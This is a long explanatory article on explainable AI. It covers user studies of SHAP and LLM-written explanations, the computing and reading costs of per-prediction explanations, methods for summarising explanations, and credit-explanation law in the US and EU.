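Even students who saw no explanation narrowed the five features to a smaller set. Some students gave up on the importance bars. One had used them a lot at first but stopped because the resulting guesses were sometimes wrong, so ignoring an explanation isn't always a sign of overload.

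The main study had 335 online participants, not counting 165 others who failed questions about how to read the display. Some participants never saw explanations. The others practised with one kind of explanation and were then tested both with and without it. The table shows how often participants correctly guessed the model's answer. Random guessing would be right half the time.

| Data | No explanation | Importance bars | Signed bars | Practised with signed bars, tested without |
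|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 68% | 80% | 86% | 80% |
| Wine | 61% | 65% | 84% | 67% |
| Forest | 58% | 62% | 95% | 57% |

People did better with signed bars than with importance bars, even though signed bars contain more information. Everyone who saw signed bars seemed to settle on adding them up. With importance bars, only 37% to 39% of sessions matched that strategy. Another 22% to 35% matched relying on fixed features, which means ignoring the explanation, and 3% to 7% matched using bar patterns. These shares are estimates, because Bin Rawshan and colleagues inferred each strategy by checking which of several simulated thinkers gave the most similar answers. The answers of 14.2% of participants looked most like guessing.

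People may have scored high with signed bars without learning anything about the model. SHAP values add up to the gap between the prediction and the average, so a person can often work out the answer by adding the bars. The last column is a better test of learning, and on the forest data people who had practised with signed bars did no better than people who had never seen an explanation. The paper describes a lasting benefit from practice as a general trend, but the benefit was statistically significant in only one of six comparisons, for importance bars on the wine data.

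The study didn't vary the number of features people saw, so its results don't show how many are too many. The researchers varied the number from one to nine for simulated users. More features made the model harder to predict without an explanation and easier with signed bars. The researchers offer this result as a hypothesis to test on people. The human results suggest that a chart with 20 features would contain many that nobody used.

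### Feeling informed

People's own ratings are a poor way to detect overload, because people can feel well informed when they aren't. Researchers measure *perceived understanding* by asking people whether they understand, and *tested understanding* by giving them a task that requires it, such as forward simulation (predicting what the model will output). *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems* (Zhang, An and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 100 user studies, reports that such studies rely on both kinds of measure.

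In an August 2026 experiment reported in *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel showed 128 people seven explanation charts, including a LIME chart for a heart-attack prediction and a heat map of a faulty circuit board. Participants saw each chart both on its own and beside a text by the language model GPT-5.6 Sol. The text explained what the predictive model did, how to read the chart, what the chart showed in this case and what the result meant in practice.

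Adding the text raised perceived understanding from 3.61 to 3.96 on a five-point scale, and trust in the prediction from 3.76 to 4.01. Perceived understanding rose for all seven charts, and most for the two that people had found hardest. People who rarely used explanation tools gained more than frequent users. Results were similar for an earlier group of 63 people who read texts by GPT-4o, an older model. If these ratings measured real understanding, they would be good evidence that a longer explanation can be easier to take in than a short one.

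The experiment never tested whether people had understood the charts, and its authors accept that a logical-sounding text might create an illusion of understanding. The reading times make such an illusion more plausible. The text beside the circuit board was nearly 200 words long, but across all the charts people spent only about 5% longer on pages with a text, an increase too small to distinguish from chance. Many may have skimmed the text or spent less time on the chart.

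The researchers had also told GPT-5.6 Sol to mention any relevant improvements in accuracy, and the circuit-board text said that heat maps had raised inspectors' accuracy from 88.6% to 96.3%. This could reasonably make a reader trust the system more without understanding the heat map any better. For high-stakes uses, Truss and colleagues recommend adding comprehension checks and error-finding tasks.

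Ratings can also mislead when an explanation contains too much of the wrong detail. In *When more precision is worse* (Müller and Klausing, 2026), 59 people judged a simulated AI that classified pictures of people near railway tracks as dangerous or not. The explanation for each decision was a set of five other pictures that the AI supposedly treated as similar. If all five had the same background as the original, the AI was probably using the background and might fail in a new place. An instruction video had warned participants about this kind of excessive similarity.

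| Feature | Average rating if all five pictures matched | Average rating if only some did |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from the tracks | 60.1 | 48.5 |
| Direction the person faced | 58.4 | 50.2 |
| What the person was doing | 57.4 | 51.2 |
| Background | 55.0 | 53.6 |

Participants rated the AI out of 100. They rightly preferred it to match the features that affect danger, but they didn't mark it down for matching the background. The small difference in the last row could be chance. When the pictures varied in distance, the most important feature, people gave higher ratings if the background stayed the same. Only 5 of the 59 participants clearly preferred varied backgrounds.

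Müller and Klausing suggest that people may have answered an easier question, whether each feature matters to danger, and so ignored the background. This is a misreading rather than overload, since every explanation contained five pictures. But it is a reason to doubt that adding precision will help people notice more faults.

### Testimony and simulation

Some evidence of overload comes from people's own descriptions of it. Meske, Brenne and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging generative AI for human understanding*, observed and interviewed six nursing staff in German home care, and interviewed six AI experts. They noted that users "only want the bottom line" during busy times but tolerate more detail on quieter evening shifts. These are a small group's accounts of what people want, and the researchers didn't measure whether shorter explanations led to better care. The accounts do suggest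 that how much people can take in depends on the time of day as well as on the person. One of the AI experts favored more detail, saying that a loan applicant should be able to ask "why exactly?" and that more context definitely helps.

Margondai and Mouloua (2026), in *The Transparency Paradox in Explainable AI*, propose a mathematical theory of when explanations begin to do harm. Its results come entirely from simulation. Each simulated user has a sense of control, which tends to grow or shrink at a rate of

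0.10 − 0.05*I* − 0.01*I*²

where *I* is the amount of information, from 0 to 5. The rate turns negative when *I* passes about 1.5, and a user whose sense of control falls far enough stops using the AI. In 1,000 simulated runs, 96% of users gave up when the system supplied information as fast as it could, compared with 47% when it adjusted the supply to their current state.

These figures can't show that too much explanation harms people, because the harm is built into the model, where a separate formula makes the quality of decisions rise with information and then fall. The simulations agreed with the theory's predictions, but this only confirms that the calculations were consistent. The theory may still be useful because experiments could prove it wrong. It predicts, for instance, that people with a larger working memory will put up with detailed explanations for longer. Margondai and Mouloua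 say that tests with people are under way.

### When fuller explanations help

Truss and his co-authors cite a meta-analysis which found that explanations improve people's performance overall, though the effect seems to vary with the type of explanation, the task and the user's expertise. The circuit boards are a favourable case because a heat map is quick to read, and an inspector who looks at the marked spot can see whether a component is missing. The accuracy figures in the text came from experiments by Senoner and colleagues, in which heat maps helped inspectors find defects without slowing them down.

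Readers who need to know how a system works in general may want a fuller explanation. In a study described by Lage's team, Kulesza and colleagues varied how completely they explained a recommendation system to people, and found that completeness was important for forming an accurate picture of it. A developer looking for faults has a similar need and usually more time than a loan officer, so the same 200 SHAP values might help the developer but overwhelm the loan officer.

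The layout of an explanation can also matter as much as its length. In a credit-scoring study by Huysmans and colleagues, people were more accurate with decision tables than with the other formats tested. Length affects both how well people understand a system and how much they rely on it. Bussone and colleagues found that very detailed explanations from clinical software increased trust but led people to rely on it too much. Short explanations, or none, prevented this overreliance but reduced trust. A hospital choosing between them would have to know whether its doctors were more likely to rely on the software too much or trust it too little.

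### What shorter explanations leave out

Every explanation already compresses the model, and shortening it leaves out still more. The simplest method is to show only the largest contributions. Suppose a bank refuses anyone with a risk score above 0.5, and the average score is 0.30. An applicant with ten features scores 0.62:

| Feature | SHAP value |
|---|---|
| High debt | +0.15 |
| Low income | +0.12 |
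| Long employment | −0.08 |
| Seven smaller features together | +0.13 |

If the bank shows only the top three, an applicant who adds them up, as the participants in *CoAX* learned to do, gets 0.30 + 0.15 + 0.12 − 0.08 = 0.49. That is below the cutoff, so it looks as if the bank should have approved the loan. A fourth line for "everything else", which the charts in *CoAX* included, would correct the total but still hide the seven features it combines. If one of them were the applicant's postcode, neither the applicant nor anyone checking the letter for discrimination would find out.

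Meske and colleagues argue that leaving out secondary factors makes an explanation less complete but not less faithful, as long as what remains is true of the model. The three SHAP values above are true of the model, yet they point to the wrong decision. Meske and colleagues also require a simplified explanation to keep whatever matters to the decision. They leave it to experts in the field and the organisation using the system to decide which factors must always appear.

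Another way to save space is to merge several features into one, such as "credit history". This works best if the reader already knows the concept. But the merged features' contributions can cancel out. If missed payments add 0.10 to the score and a long borrowing record subtracts 0.10, the merged bar has zero length, and the applicant never learns that the missed payments counted.

A system can also begin with a one-sentence answer and give details on request. The bank then keeps the full explanation, and a busy loan officer can stop after the first line. Earlier reviews that Zhang and colleagues discuss found that static explanations are still more common than interactive ones, but that letting users ask for clarification is among the most common interactive features. Truss's team points out that systems that answer questions about a model assume people know what to ask. An applicant who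 reads that the main factor was high debt has no particular reason to ask about postcodes.

Contrastive answers shorten an explanation by mentioning only what separates two cases. If a refused applicant asks why a colleague on the same low salary got a loan, the bank can reply that the colleague had less debt. This answers the question but omits everything the two have in common, including their low salary. Under the earlier model, which refused only applicants with both a low income and high debt, a higher income would also have secured the loan, but the applicant wouldn't learn this from the comparison.

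Some remedies add a little information rather than remove it. The note about unusual apartments added one piece of text and nearly eliminated the difference in missed errors. A bank could flag applications unlike those its model was trained on, or ask loan officers for their own assessment before showing them the model's. The evidence for asking first is weaker because it comes from comparing separate experiments. Flags also require someone to decide in advance what counts as unusual, and officers who learn to rely on them may look less carefully at unflagged applications.

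## What it costs to explain predictions one by one

A bank can spend an hour explaining one refused loan, but a firm that explains every prediction has to compute each explanation, store it, check that it is stable, and pay people to read it and act on it. Any of these can be the largest cost, depending on the model and on who uses the explanations.

Suppose a firm makes 1 million predictions a day with a model that has 40 features, and explains each one with the general-purpose version of SHAP. For each explanation, SHAP samples 2,000 subsets of the features. It fills in the features left out of each subset with values from 100 reference cases and averages the model's outputs, so one explanation takes 200,000 runs of the model. The firm's computer can run the model a million times a second, and a person needs two minutes to read an explanation.

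| Cost | Calculation | Daily total |
|---|---|---|
| Storing | 1 million × 40 | 40 million numbers |
| Computing | 1 million × 200,000 | 200 billion runs, or about 56 hours |
| Checking stability with five models | 5 × 200 billion | 1 trillion runs, or about 280 hours |
| Reading | 1 million × 2 minutes | About 33,000 hours, or 4,200 eight-hour working days |

Storing the attributions is easy. At four bytes per number, a year's worth takes up about 58 gigabytes, which fits on a memory stick. Computing them is harder. Each day's attributions take one computer 56 hours, so the firm needs three such computers to keep up. Reading them all would take about 4,200 full-time employees.

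The third row uses 25 models, the smallest number that Caraker and colleagues accept for their test of unstable rankings. Averaging over that many would take 58 days of computing for each day's predictions. The firm could instead check a random sample. Explaining 1,000 predictions under five models takes about 17 minutes, plus the time to train the extra models. This would show how often explanations change between models, but not whether a particular customer's explanation does.

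Acting on an explanation also takes time. In fraud detection, an analyst who finds a payment suspicious passes it to a senior analyst for review. *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* (2022) adds a time penalty for each such case. If 1% of the firm's explanations led to a ten-minute review, the reviews would take another 1,700 hours a day.

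### Why exact SHAP values are expensive

The firm samples 2,000 subsets of the 40 features because there are 2⁴⁰ in total, or about 1.1 trillion. Trying them all with 100 reference cases would take the firm's computer three and a half years for a single explanation, and adding one more feature would double the time.

A better algorithm can avoid trying every subset, but only for some models. *On the Tractability of SHAP Explanations* (2020) proves that exact values can be calculated quickly for linear regression and decision trees if the features are independent. For logistic regression and for neural networks with a common type of unit, the problem is "#P-hard", meaning it is at least as hard as counting all the solutions to a logical puzzle. Every known algorithm for that task takes time that grows exponentially with the size of the puzzle in the worst case.

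Logistic regression is on the hard list because its last step turns a weighted sum into a probability, even though a person can read the whole formula. A bank can avoid this difficulty by explaining the weighted sum instead. That sum is a linear model, so its interventional SHAP values take only one multiplication per feature, but the explanation then uses a less familiar scale than probability.

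The choice of value function also affects how hard SHAP values are to compute. *On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values* (2025) proves that interventional SHAP has a fast algorithm for tree ensembles that predict a number, even when the features depend on one another in certain ways. By contrast, the 2020 paper proves that SHAP as Lundberg and Lee first defined it is #P-hard when the data are the rows of a dataset. Software advertised as computing exact values for trees is therefore exact for particular versions of SHAP.

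### How tree algorithms avoid the subsets

SHAP values are easier to compute for trees because only a few features determine whether an input reaches a given leaf, where the tree assigns its final value. A leaf at the end of a path with six splits depends on at most six of the 40 features. SHAP values are also additive, so an algorithm can compute them for each leaf separately and sum the results.

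The method Lundberg and colleagues introduced in 2018 sends all the feature subsets down the tree at once and tracks what share of them reaches each leaf. It keeps a separate count for each subset size because the SHAP formula weights sizes differently. According to *Explainable AI for Trees* (2019), the work per prediction grows in proportion to TLD², where T is the number of trees, L the number of leaves per tree and D the depth. For earlier exact methods, it grew in proportion to TLM2^M, where M is the number of features. For 300 trees with 64 leaves each, a depth of six and 40 features, TLD² is about 700,000 and TLM2^M is about 8 × 10¹⁷.

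Nadel and Wettenstein (2025), in *From Decision Trees to Boolean Logic*, found a shortcut for interventional SHAP, which compares an applicant with many reference people. Take one applicant, one reference person and one leaf. At each split on the way to the leaf, there are four possibilities:

- If both people would continue towards the leaf, the feature makes no difference.
- If only the applicant would, the prediction reaches the leaf only when the feature is known.
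- If only the reference person would, it reaches the leaf only when the feature is unknown.
- If neither would, it never reaches the leaf.

Suppose *p* features have to be known and *q* have to be unknown, and the leaf has the value *w*. Each of the *p* features then receives

w / [ p × C(p + q, p) ]

where C(p + q, p) is the number of ways to choose *p* items from *p* + *q*. Each of the *q* features receives the same expression with *p* and *q* swapped and a minus sign in front.

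The earlier lending model refuses only people with both low income and high debt, so the leaf for that combination has a value of 1 and every other leaf has a value of 0. The refused applicant has both problems, and the four combinations of income and debt are equally common among the reference people.

| Reference person | Credit to low income | Credit to high debt |
|---|---|---|
| Neither problem | 0.5 | 0.5 |
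| Low income only | 0 | 1 |
| High debt only | 1 | 0 |
| Both problems | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 0.375 | 0.375 |

The averages match the SHAP values from the original calculation.

The algorithm also reduces the number of comparisons. At each split on a path, a person would either follow the path or leave it, so a path with six splits has only 2⁶ = 64 possible patterns. The algorithm counts how many reference people have each pattern, then processes each pattern once. Without this grouping, explaining 3 million people against 5 million reference people would involve 15 trillion pairs.

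### Measured run times for trees

Older run times are a poor guide to how long tree explanations take now. *Fast TreeSHAP* (2021) reported that explaining 20 million predictions from a forest of 400 trees could take 15 hours on a 100-core server. That is about a quarter of a second of one core's time per explanation.

Nadel and Wettenstein compared methods on a network intrusion dataset with 127 features, where about 3 million rows had to be explained using 4.9 million reference rows. For a model of 100 trees, they estimated that the standard algorithm from 2020 would take eight years. A method from 2023 took 44 minutes, while theirs took 162 seconds on an ordinary processor and 16 seconds on a graphics card. If the illustrative firm used a similar model, it could explain a day's predictions in under three minutes.

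The eight-year figure exaggerates the practical gain, because nobody would have run that calculation. The standard software package used only the first 100 reference rows, even when the user supplied more. If run time is proportional to the number of reference rows, the calculation would have taken about an hour and a half with 100. This shortcut made the reference population much smaller, which a user might not have noticed.

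Deep trees still require a lot of computation. In *WOODELF-HD*, Wettenstein, Nadel and Boker (2026) explained predictions for about 118,000 card payments against 472,000 reference payments, using 100 trees of various depths.

| Tree depth | Standard package (estimated) | 2025 algorithm | 2026 algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 33 days | 12 seconds | 14 seconds |
| 12 | 97 days | 58 minutes | 104 seconds |
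| 15 | 134 days | 36 hours (estimated) | 285 seconds |
| 21 | 209 days | Out of memory | 3 hours |

One step of the 2025 algorithm grows as 3^D, where D is the tree depth, while the corresponding step of the newer algorithm grows roughly as 2^D. At a depth of 12, 3^D is 531,441 and 2^D is 4,096. The difference matters in practice because a study of 38 datasets, cited by Wettenstein and colleagues, found that the best maximum depth for XGBoost was around 13.

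Other versions of SHAP have become faster too. *Quadrature-TreeSHAP* (2026) reports a median speed-up of 3.84 times over the usual tree algorithm on an ordinary processor. On a graphics card, *QuadraSHAP* (2026) explained a batch of 64 cases from a 32-tree model in 1.4 milliseconds.

A developer can also save time by using fewer trees, though the choice of software and algorithm matters at least as much as the size of the model. In *Dynamic Features Adaptation in Networking* (2025), SHAP took 216 seconds to explain 100 predictions from a forest of 100 trees and 1,129 seconds for a forest of 500. Both forests had a test accuracy of 0.99, so the extra 400 trees made explanations take five times as long with no visible gain in accuracy. At about 11 seconds each, a million explanations from the larger forest would take 131 days.

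### What sampling and learned explainers give up

For most other models the firm has to approximate, usually by trying a random selection of the subsets. The error typically shrinks with the square root of the number of samples, so halving it takes four times as many model runs.

How many runs are practical depends on how long each one takes. *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values* (2026) tests sampling methods on simulated models that take between 0.001 and 1 second to evaluate each subset. At those speeds, evaluating 2,000 subsets one at a time takes between two seconds and 33 minutes. Using several computers shortens the wait but doesn't reduce the total computation.

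The firm could also replace its 100 reference cases with one, which would cut the daily computing time from 56 hours to 33 minutes. But the explanations would then mean something different, because they would compare each prediction with a different reference.

A *learned explainer* is a second model that predicts the attributions directly. Developers train it on explanations already computed for many examples, or on sampled subsets, and it then produces each new explanation in a single pass. In tests on text classifiers, the learned explainers in *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) produced each explanation within 50 milliseconds, 400 to 600 times faster than a SHAP approximation with 2,000 samples. On restaurant reviews, their scores correlated at only about 0.6 with the reference scores, which were themselves approximate.

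In *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026) trained explainers for eight versions of SHAP on five datasets, including real card payments. They checked how often the trained explainer's top feature matched that of a slower sampling method run with many samples.

| Version of SHAP | Same top feature |
|---|---|
| All-zero reference | 90% |
| Interventional | 80% |
| Conditional | 63% |
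| Counterfactual reference | 53% |

The paper describes this fidelity as high. At 80%, though, the illustrative firm would give 200,000 explanations a day with a different main feature. In some of these, the top features would be nearly tied, so their order would hardly matter, but customers can't tell whether theirs is one of them.

Training a learned explainer also takes computation, which is only recovered if the explainer is used for enough explanations. *OperatorSHAP* (2026) points out that few people outside industry need that many before changing the model. Each time the firm retrains its model, it would have to retrain or at least recheck the explainer.

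### What people's time buys

Oliveira e Silva's team also measured how explanations affected people's work. Thirty-seven participants, five of them professional fraud analysts, completed 3,735 case reviews. The screen showed the model's score and, in most cases, a chart of the four features with the largest SHAP values and short sentences about them. None of the eight versions of the explanation reliably improved accuracy or saved time compared with no explanation. The all-zero version, one of those that need the least computation, made a typical review take about 16% longer, and participants found it less clear than average. Several versions made people more confident without making them more accurate.

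An earlier fraud study, *How can I choose an explainer?* (2021), did find that people decided faster with explanations. But they also decided faster with the model's score alone, so the explanations may have added little. Their decisions were better when they saw only the data. A firm therefore can't assume that faster work will make up for the time people spend reading explanations.

### Language models

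Explaining generated text requires many more scores. Language models read and write *tokens*, which are words or parts of words. If a prompt has 2,000 tokens and the answer has 500, scoring every input token's effect on every output token produces a million scores. A million such answers a day would produce a trillion scores, or about 4 terabytes at four bytes per score, compared with 160 megabytes for the model with 40 features.

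Run times vary widely between methods. *Tokengeist* (2026), which traces parts of a conversation back to their sources, timed several methods on a model with 7 billion parameters. Reading the attention weights took about 0.2 seconds for each piece of output explained. A method that removed parts of the text and ran the model 64 times took 9.5 seconds on one set of conversations and 25.5 seconds on another. Following the sources back through earlier turns raised these times to 23.3 and 70 seconds.

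For long inputs, speeding up explanations can also reduce their quality. One attribution method took 1,230 seconds to process 1,000 inputs of 2,048 tokens each, according to *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (2026). Splitting the inputs into overlapping windows cut this to 690 seconds but lowered a measure of the explanations' quality from 0.58 to 0.54.

Scoring sentences instead of tokens is a simpler way to reduce the number of scores. With 20 tokens per sentence, the prompt has 100 sentences and the answer has 25, which leaves 2,500 scores. These scores don't show which word in a sentence mattered.

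### Choosing representative explanations

A developer who wants to understand the model as a whole can read a selection of explanations rather than all of them. Ribeiro and colleagues proposed in 2016 that the developer decide how many to read. Their method arranges the explanations in a table, with a row for each case and a column for each feature, and picks rows that together cover the most important features. It avoids explanations that repeat what earlier picks covered.

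*ExplainReduce* (Seppäläinen, Guo and Puolamäki, 2025) selects from the explanations. It is based on the idea that a formula fitted near one input, such as LIME's weighted sum, often works for many similar inputs.

1. Generate a few hundred local explanations.
2. Use each one to predict the model's output for every case, and record the errors.
3. Pick the explanation that reduces the average error most, then keep adding the one that helps most alongside those already chosen.
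4. Assign each case to the chosen explanation that fits it best.

On many of the 12 datasets tested, five explanations matched the model about as well as the full set of 500, and selecting them took seconds. Starting from a random sample of 500 was also usually enough, so the firm in the example would need under two minutes of computing instead of 56 hours. A developer could read the five explanations in ten minutes.

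This method works only with explanations that can make predictions for new inputs. It is also not obvious which of the five explanations applies to a new customer, so Seppäläinen and colleagues used the one belonging to the most similar earlier case. That may be good enough for a developer, but a customer who wants to know why they were refused still needs their own explanation. Because the method minimises average error, it is unlikely to reserve one of the five explanations for a group that makes up 0.1% of cases.

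### A cue that clustering exposed

Clustering sorts all the explanations into groups, so that a person can look at a few from each. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, did this with heat maps from image classifiers. They computed a map for every picture of a class, grouped similar maps automatically, and examined the groups. One classifier's maps for horse pictures fell into four groups. One group highlighted horses with riders, another highlighted hurdles and other riding equipment, and the other two highlighted the watermark described earlier.

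The researchers had found the watermark before clustering. Clustering gave a more impressive result on a neural network's heat maps for aeroplanes, which fell into clearly separate groups. In one group, the network relied on the borders of the picture, where software had added padding to make the image square, mostly plain blue for aeroplanes. The team had already inspected maps from all 20 classes by hand without noticing that the network used the padding.

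They then changed how the software padded the pictures, and the network's output changed substantially. The heat maps alone could not have confirmed that the padding mattered, as the cat and dog experiments showed.

Clustering reduces how many maps people have to read, but the firm still has to compute every map it wants to group, and people still have to judge the groups. *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (2019) reports that comparing the results by hand becomes infeasible when a dataset has many classes, and it extends the method to help identify suspicious ones. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, found that the method worked poorly with complex features and when some groups were very small, which are often cases that a person would also miss.

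### What an average can hide

The cheapest summary is an average over all predictions, which turns 40 million daily numbers into 40. But positive and negative effects can cancel. Herbinger and colleagues give an example in which a model's output includes the term

3 × A × B

where A averages zero and B is equally likely to be 1 or −1, independently of A. Raising A by one adds 3 to the output for half the cases and subtracts 3 for the other half.

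Among people with A = 1, the SHAP value of A is 1.5 if B is 1 and −1.5 if B is −1. The average is zero, so A looks irrelevant. Developers often ignore the signs when averaging, which gives 1.5 here. This shows that A matters but hides its opposite effects in the two groups. If B recorded which of two regions a customer lived in, the bank could miss that A helped customers in one region and harmed them in the other.

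Separate summaries for each value of B solve this, and GRANITE can search for such splits automatically. With 40 features and four groups, the developer reads 160 averages, still far fewer than 40 million. Plotting the individual SHAP values before averaging them is a quick check, because two opposite clusters are easy to see.

### Which cost is largest

If a person reads every explanation, reading usually takes the most time. The illustrative firm spends 0.2 seconds computing each explanation and 120 seconds reading it. Computing would take longer than reading only if the model ran fewer than about 1,700 times a second. Even the 70-second method for language models takes less time than the reading.

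Computing time becomes the main constraint when explanations go straight into automatic letters or monitoring software, especially if the model is slow and there is no fast, exact algorithm for explaining it. A fraud system that must respond within milliseconds has a stricter limit, because adding computers may let it explain more predictions per day without making any single explanation fast enough. Computing time is now rarely the obstacle for tree models of moderate depth.

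Storage is mainly a concern for explanations that score individual tokens or pixels. A firm can often avoid storing these scores by keeping the input, the exact model and the explanation settings, then recomputing an explanation when someone asks for it. Stability checks are most burdensome for firms that retrain often, because every new version of a model needs its own set of comparison models.

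Faster algorithms don't reduce the time people need to read explanations. Ten people working all day can read 2,400 of the firm's explanations, which cover 0.24% of its predictions.

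## Deciding which predictions are worth explaining

A bank whose staff can read only a small fraction of its explanations has to choose which ones are worth reading. The useful questions are who will use an explanation, for which decision, what they might do differently because of it, and how anyone would notice if it were wrong. The choice can't start from the explanation method because, as *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* argues, how good an explanation is depends on who receives it, what they want it for and the circumstances.

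| Who uses it | Decision | What could change | How someone would notice an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refused applicant | Whether to reapply or complain | The applicant pays off a debt or corrects a record | The bank runs the model on the changed application before sending the letter |
| Loan officer | Whether to overrule the model | The applicant gets a different decision | A colleague reviews the file without seeing the explanation |
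| Developer | Whether to fix the model | The developer removes a feature or adds data | Altering the suspect feature has no effect on the output |
| Auditor | Whether the lender obeyed the law | The lender has to change its practice | The auditor reruns the stored model on similar applications |

If nobody can say what an explanation would change, it probably isn't worth producing. *Beware* describes a hypothetical credit card company that tells customers why it did not flag their payments as fraud. At $0.01 of computing per explanation and 100 million payments a day, the company would spend $1 million a day on explanations that customers don't want. Sarkar cites interviews and diary studies of media recommendations and search autocompletion, in which people understood the systems without explanations and rarely wanted any.

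The question of whether anyone would notice an error is easy to overlook. In one example in *Beware*, an explanation cites an applicant's employment stability, which the model never uses. The applicant can't tell, but the bank could find out by changing that entry and rerunning the model. Even an accurate explanation can do harm. In another example, a judge throws out a plea agreement because an explanation lists the defendant's unstable employment and criminal record as the most important features, although the model predicted a low risk of reoffending.

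An explanation therefore has to do enough good to outweigh its cost and the harm it occasionally does. In *Flexible and Context-Specific AI Explainability*, Beaudouin, Bloch and colleagues (2020) hold that explanations are useful to society only when their total benefits exceed their costs, and they propose three steps for judging this. An organisation first establishes the context, including the audience, the possible harm and the law. It then looks at which technical tools are available. Finally, it chooses how much global and local explanation to provide in view of the costs, of which the paper identifies seven kinds.

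### A rule for one common case

That principle becomes a simple rule when an employee reads an explanation before settling a decision. Have the explanation read if

p × b − e × h > cost of reading + cost of computing

Here p is the chance that the explanation corrects a wrong decision, and b is the value of that correction. e is the chance that the explanation makes a right decision wrong, and h is the resulting harm. Both chances count only changes from what the same employee would have decided using the score and the file alone.

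The figures in this example are invented. Suppose reading an explanation takes $2 of a loan officer's time, computing it costs almost nothing, and b and h are both $500. Across all applications, p is 0.2% and e is 0.1%, so an explanation is worth 0.002 × $500 − 0.001 × $500 = $0.50. That is less than $2, so the bank should not have officers read every explanation. On applications the bank has flagged as unusual, p is 3% and e is 0.5%, so an explanation is worth $15 − $2.50 = $12.50. That is more than $2, so officers should read the explanations for those applications.

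If the bank flags 1,000 of its 20,000 applications, these figures also determine what happens in the rest.

| Explanations read | Wrong decisions corrected | Right decisions spoiled | Value of the changes | Cost of reading | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 20,000 | 40 | 20 | $10,000 | $40,000 | −$30,000 |
| The 1,000 flagged | 30 | 5 | $12,500 | $2,000 | +$10,500 |
| The 19,000 unflagged | 10 | 15 | −$2,500 | $38,000 | −$40,500 |

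Among the unflagged applications, the explanations spoil more decisions than they correct. Reading them would make matters worse even if it took no time.

The value of p depends on both how often the model is wrong and how good the explanation is. If 20% of the decisions on flagged applications are wrong, and the explanation leads officers to correct 15% of those, p is 3%. If only 2% were wrong, the same explanation would give a p of 0.3%, worth $1.50, which is less than the cost of reading it even if the explanation never did any harm. As a model improves, fewer of its explanations are worth the cost of reading them.

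Good flags therefore matter a great deal. A bank might flag applications unlike its training data, cases where equally accurate models disagree about the decision, or very large loans. A score close to the cutoff can be a poor flag, though it is the obvious one. If the bank has set the cutoff where it expects to break even, it expects to make about as much from lending to a borderline applicant as from refusing, so correcting one of these decisions gains it little on average.

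An explanation may be worth far more to the applicant than to the bank, so the rule's result depends on whose losses it includes. If b and h covered only the bank's own stake, say $100, an explanation of a flagged case would be worth $2.50, barely more than the cost of the time spent reading it. Beaudouin and colleagues refer to total social benefits, which suggests including the applicant's losses too. A bank has little commercial reason to include them, which is one argument for legal duties to explain.

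### Estimating the numbers with a pilot

A bank could estimate p and e by having officers decide 2,000 flagged applications from the score and the file, then showing them the explanations and letting them revise their decisions. If the invented figures were right, about 60 revisions would correct a wrong decision and 10 would make a right one wrong. The net rate would be 2.5%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 1.7% to 3.3%, so an explanation would be worth between $8.40 and $16.60. The bank could then be confident that reading the explanations was worthwhile.

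Some officers will change their minds simply because they look at a case twice. The pilot therefore needs a second group of similar applications that officers reconsider without an explanation, so that the bank can subtract those changes. Asking officers to decide first may also alter the result, since people in the apartment-price experiments corrected the model's mistakes better when they had made their own estimate beforehand. The pilot's results would then apply only if officers also decided first in their everyday work.

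It is harder to tell which decisions were wrong. Repayment shows whether an approved loan was a good idea, but a refused applicant never gets the chance to repay. The bank could ask senior officers to judge a sample of complete files without telling them what the model or the first officer decided. It could also lend to a small random sample of applicants it would normally refuse, which gives better evidence but costs money when they default.

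The pilot should include some unflagged applications, because otherwise the bank won't learn what its flags miss. This sample would have to be much larger to give a precise answer, since on the invented figures, 2,000 applications chosen at random from the whole pool would produce only about four corrections and two spoiled decisions.

### What the law requires regardless

The rule applies only to what employees read. A lender must still give people the reasons they are legally entitled to, whatever the result of the calculation.

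In the United States, Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, requires a lender to notify a refused consumer within 30 days of receiving a completed application. The lender must either state the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant that they have 60 days to ask for them. Saying that the applicant did not reach a qualifying score isn't enough. The official comment sets no fixed number of reasons but says that more than four are unlikely to help the applicant. It also lets a lender name a factor without saying how it counted against the applicant, so "length of residence" is acceptable. A lawful notice can therefore tell an applicant much less than a counterfactual would.

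The comment describes two acceptable ways to pick the reasons from a credit-scoring system. A lender can pick the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below the average for all applicants, or furthest below the average for applicants who only just passed. The two methods can produce letters that give the same applicant different reasons.

| | Income points | Debt points | Largest shortfall |
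|---|---|---|---|
| This applicant | 20 | 10 | |
| Average of all applicants | 25 | 20 | Debt, by 10 |
| Average of those who just passed | 32 | 18 | Income, by 12 |

Both letters would be lawful and accurate. The main reason can also change when a lender retrains its model, as the experiments on equally good models showed.

European law puts more weight on whether the person can understand the explanation. In February 2025 the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on a case in which a phone company had refused an Austrian a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people subject to such automated decisions a right to meaningful information about the logic involved. The court held that Dun & Bradstreet must explain, concisely and intelligibly, the procedure and principles it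 actually applied to the person's data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step satisfies this duty.

An explanation must describe what was "actually applied", so a merely plausible one is not enough, and because the court rejected formulas, neither is one that nobody can understand. The court suggested that it might be enough to tell the person how far a change in their data would have changed the result, which is close to a counterfactual explanation. A company that claims a trade secret must give the disputed information to the regulator or court, which then decides how much the person may see.

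The Consumer Credit Directive now adds a right to human intervention. Applicants can ask for an explanation, put their own case and request a review of the decision.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act covers a wider range of decisions. According to the text in RGPD's *Article 86 Right to explanation of individual decision-making*, it applies when an organisation bases a decision on the output of certain high-risk AI systems. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects on a person, and that person must consider the effects harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. They can then obtain "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

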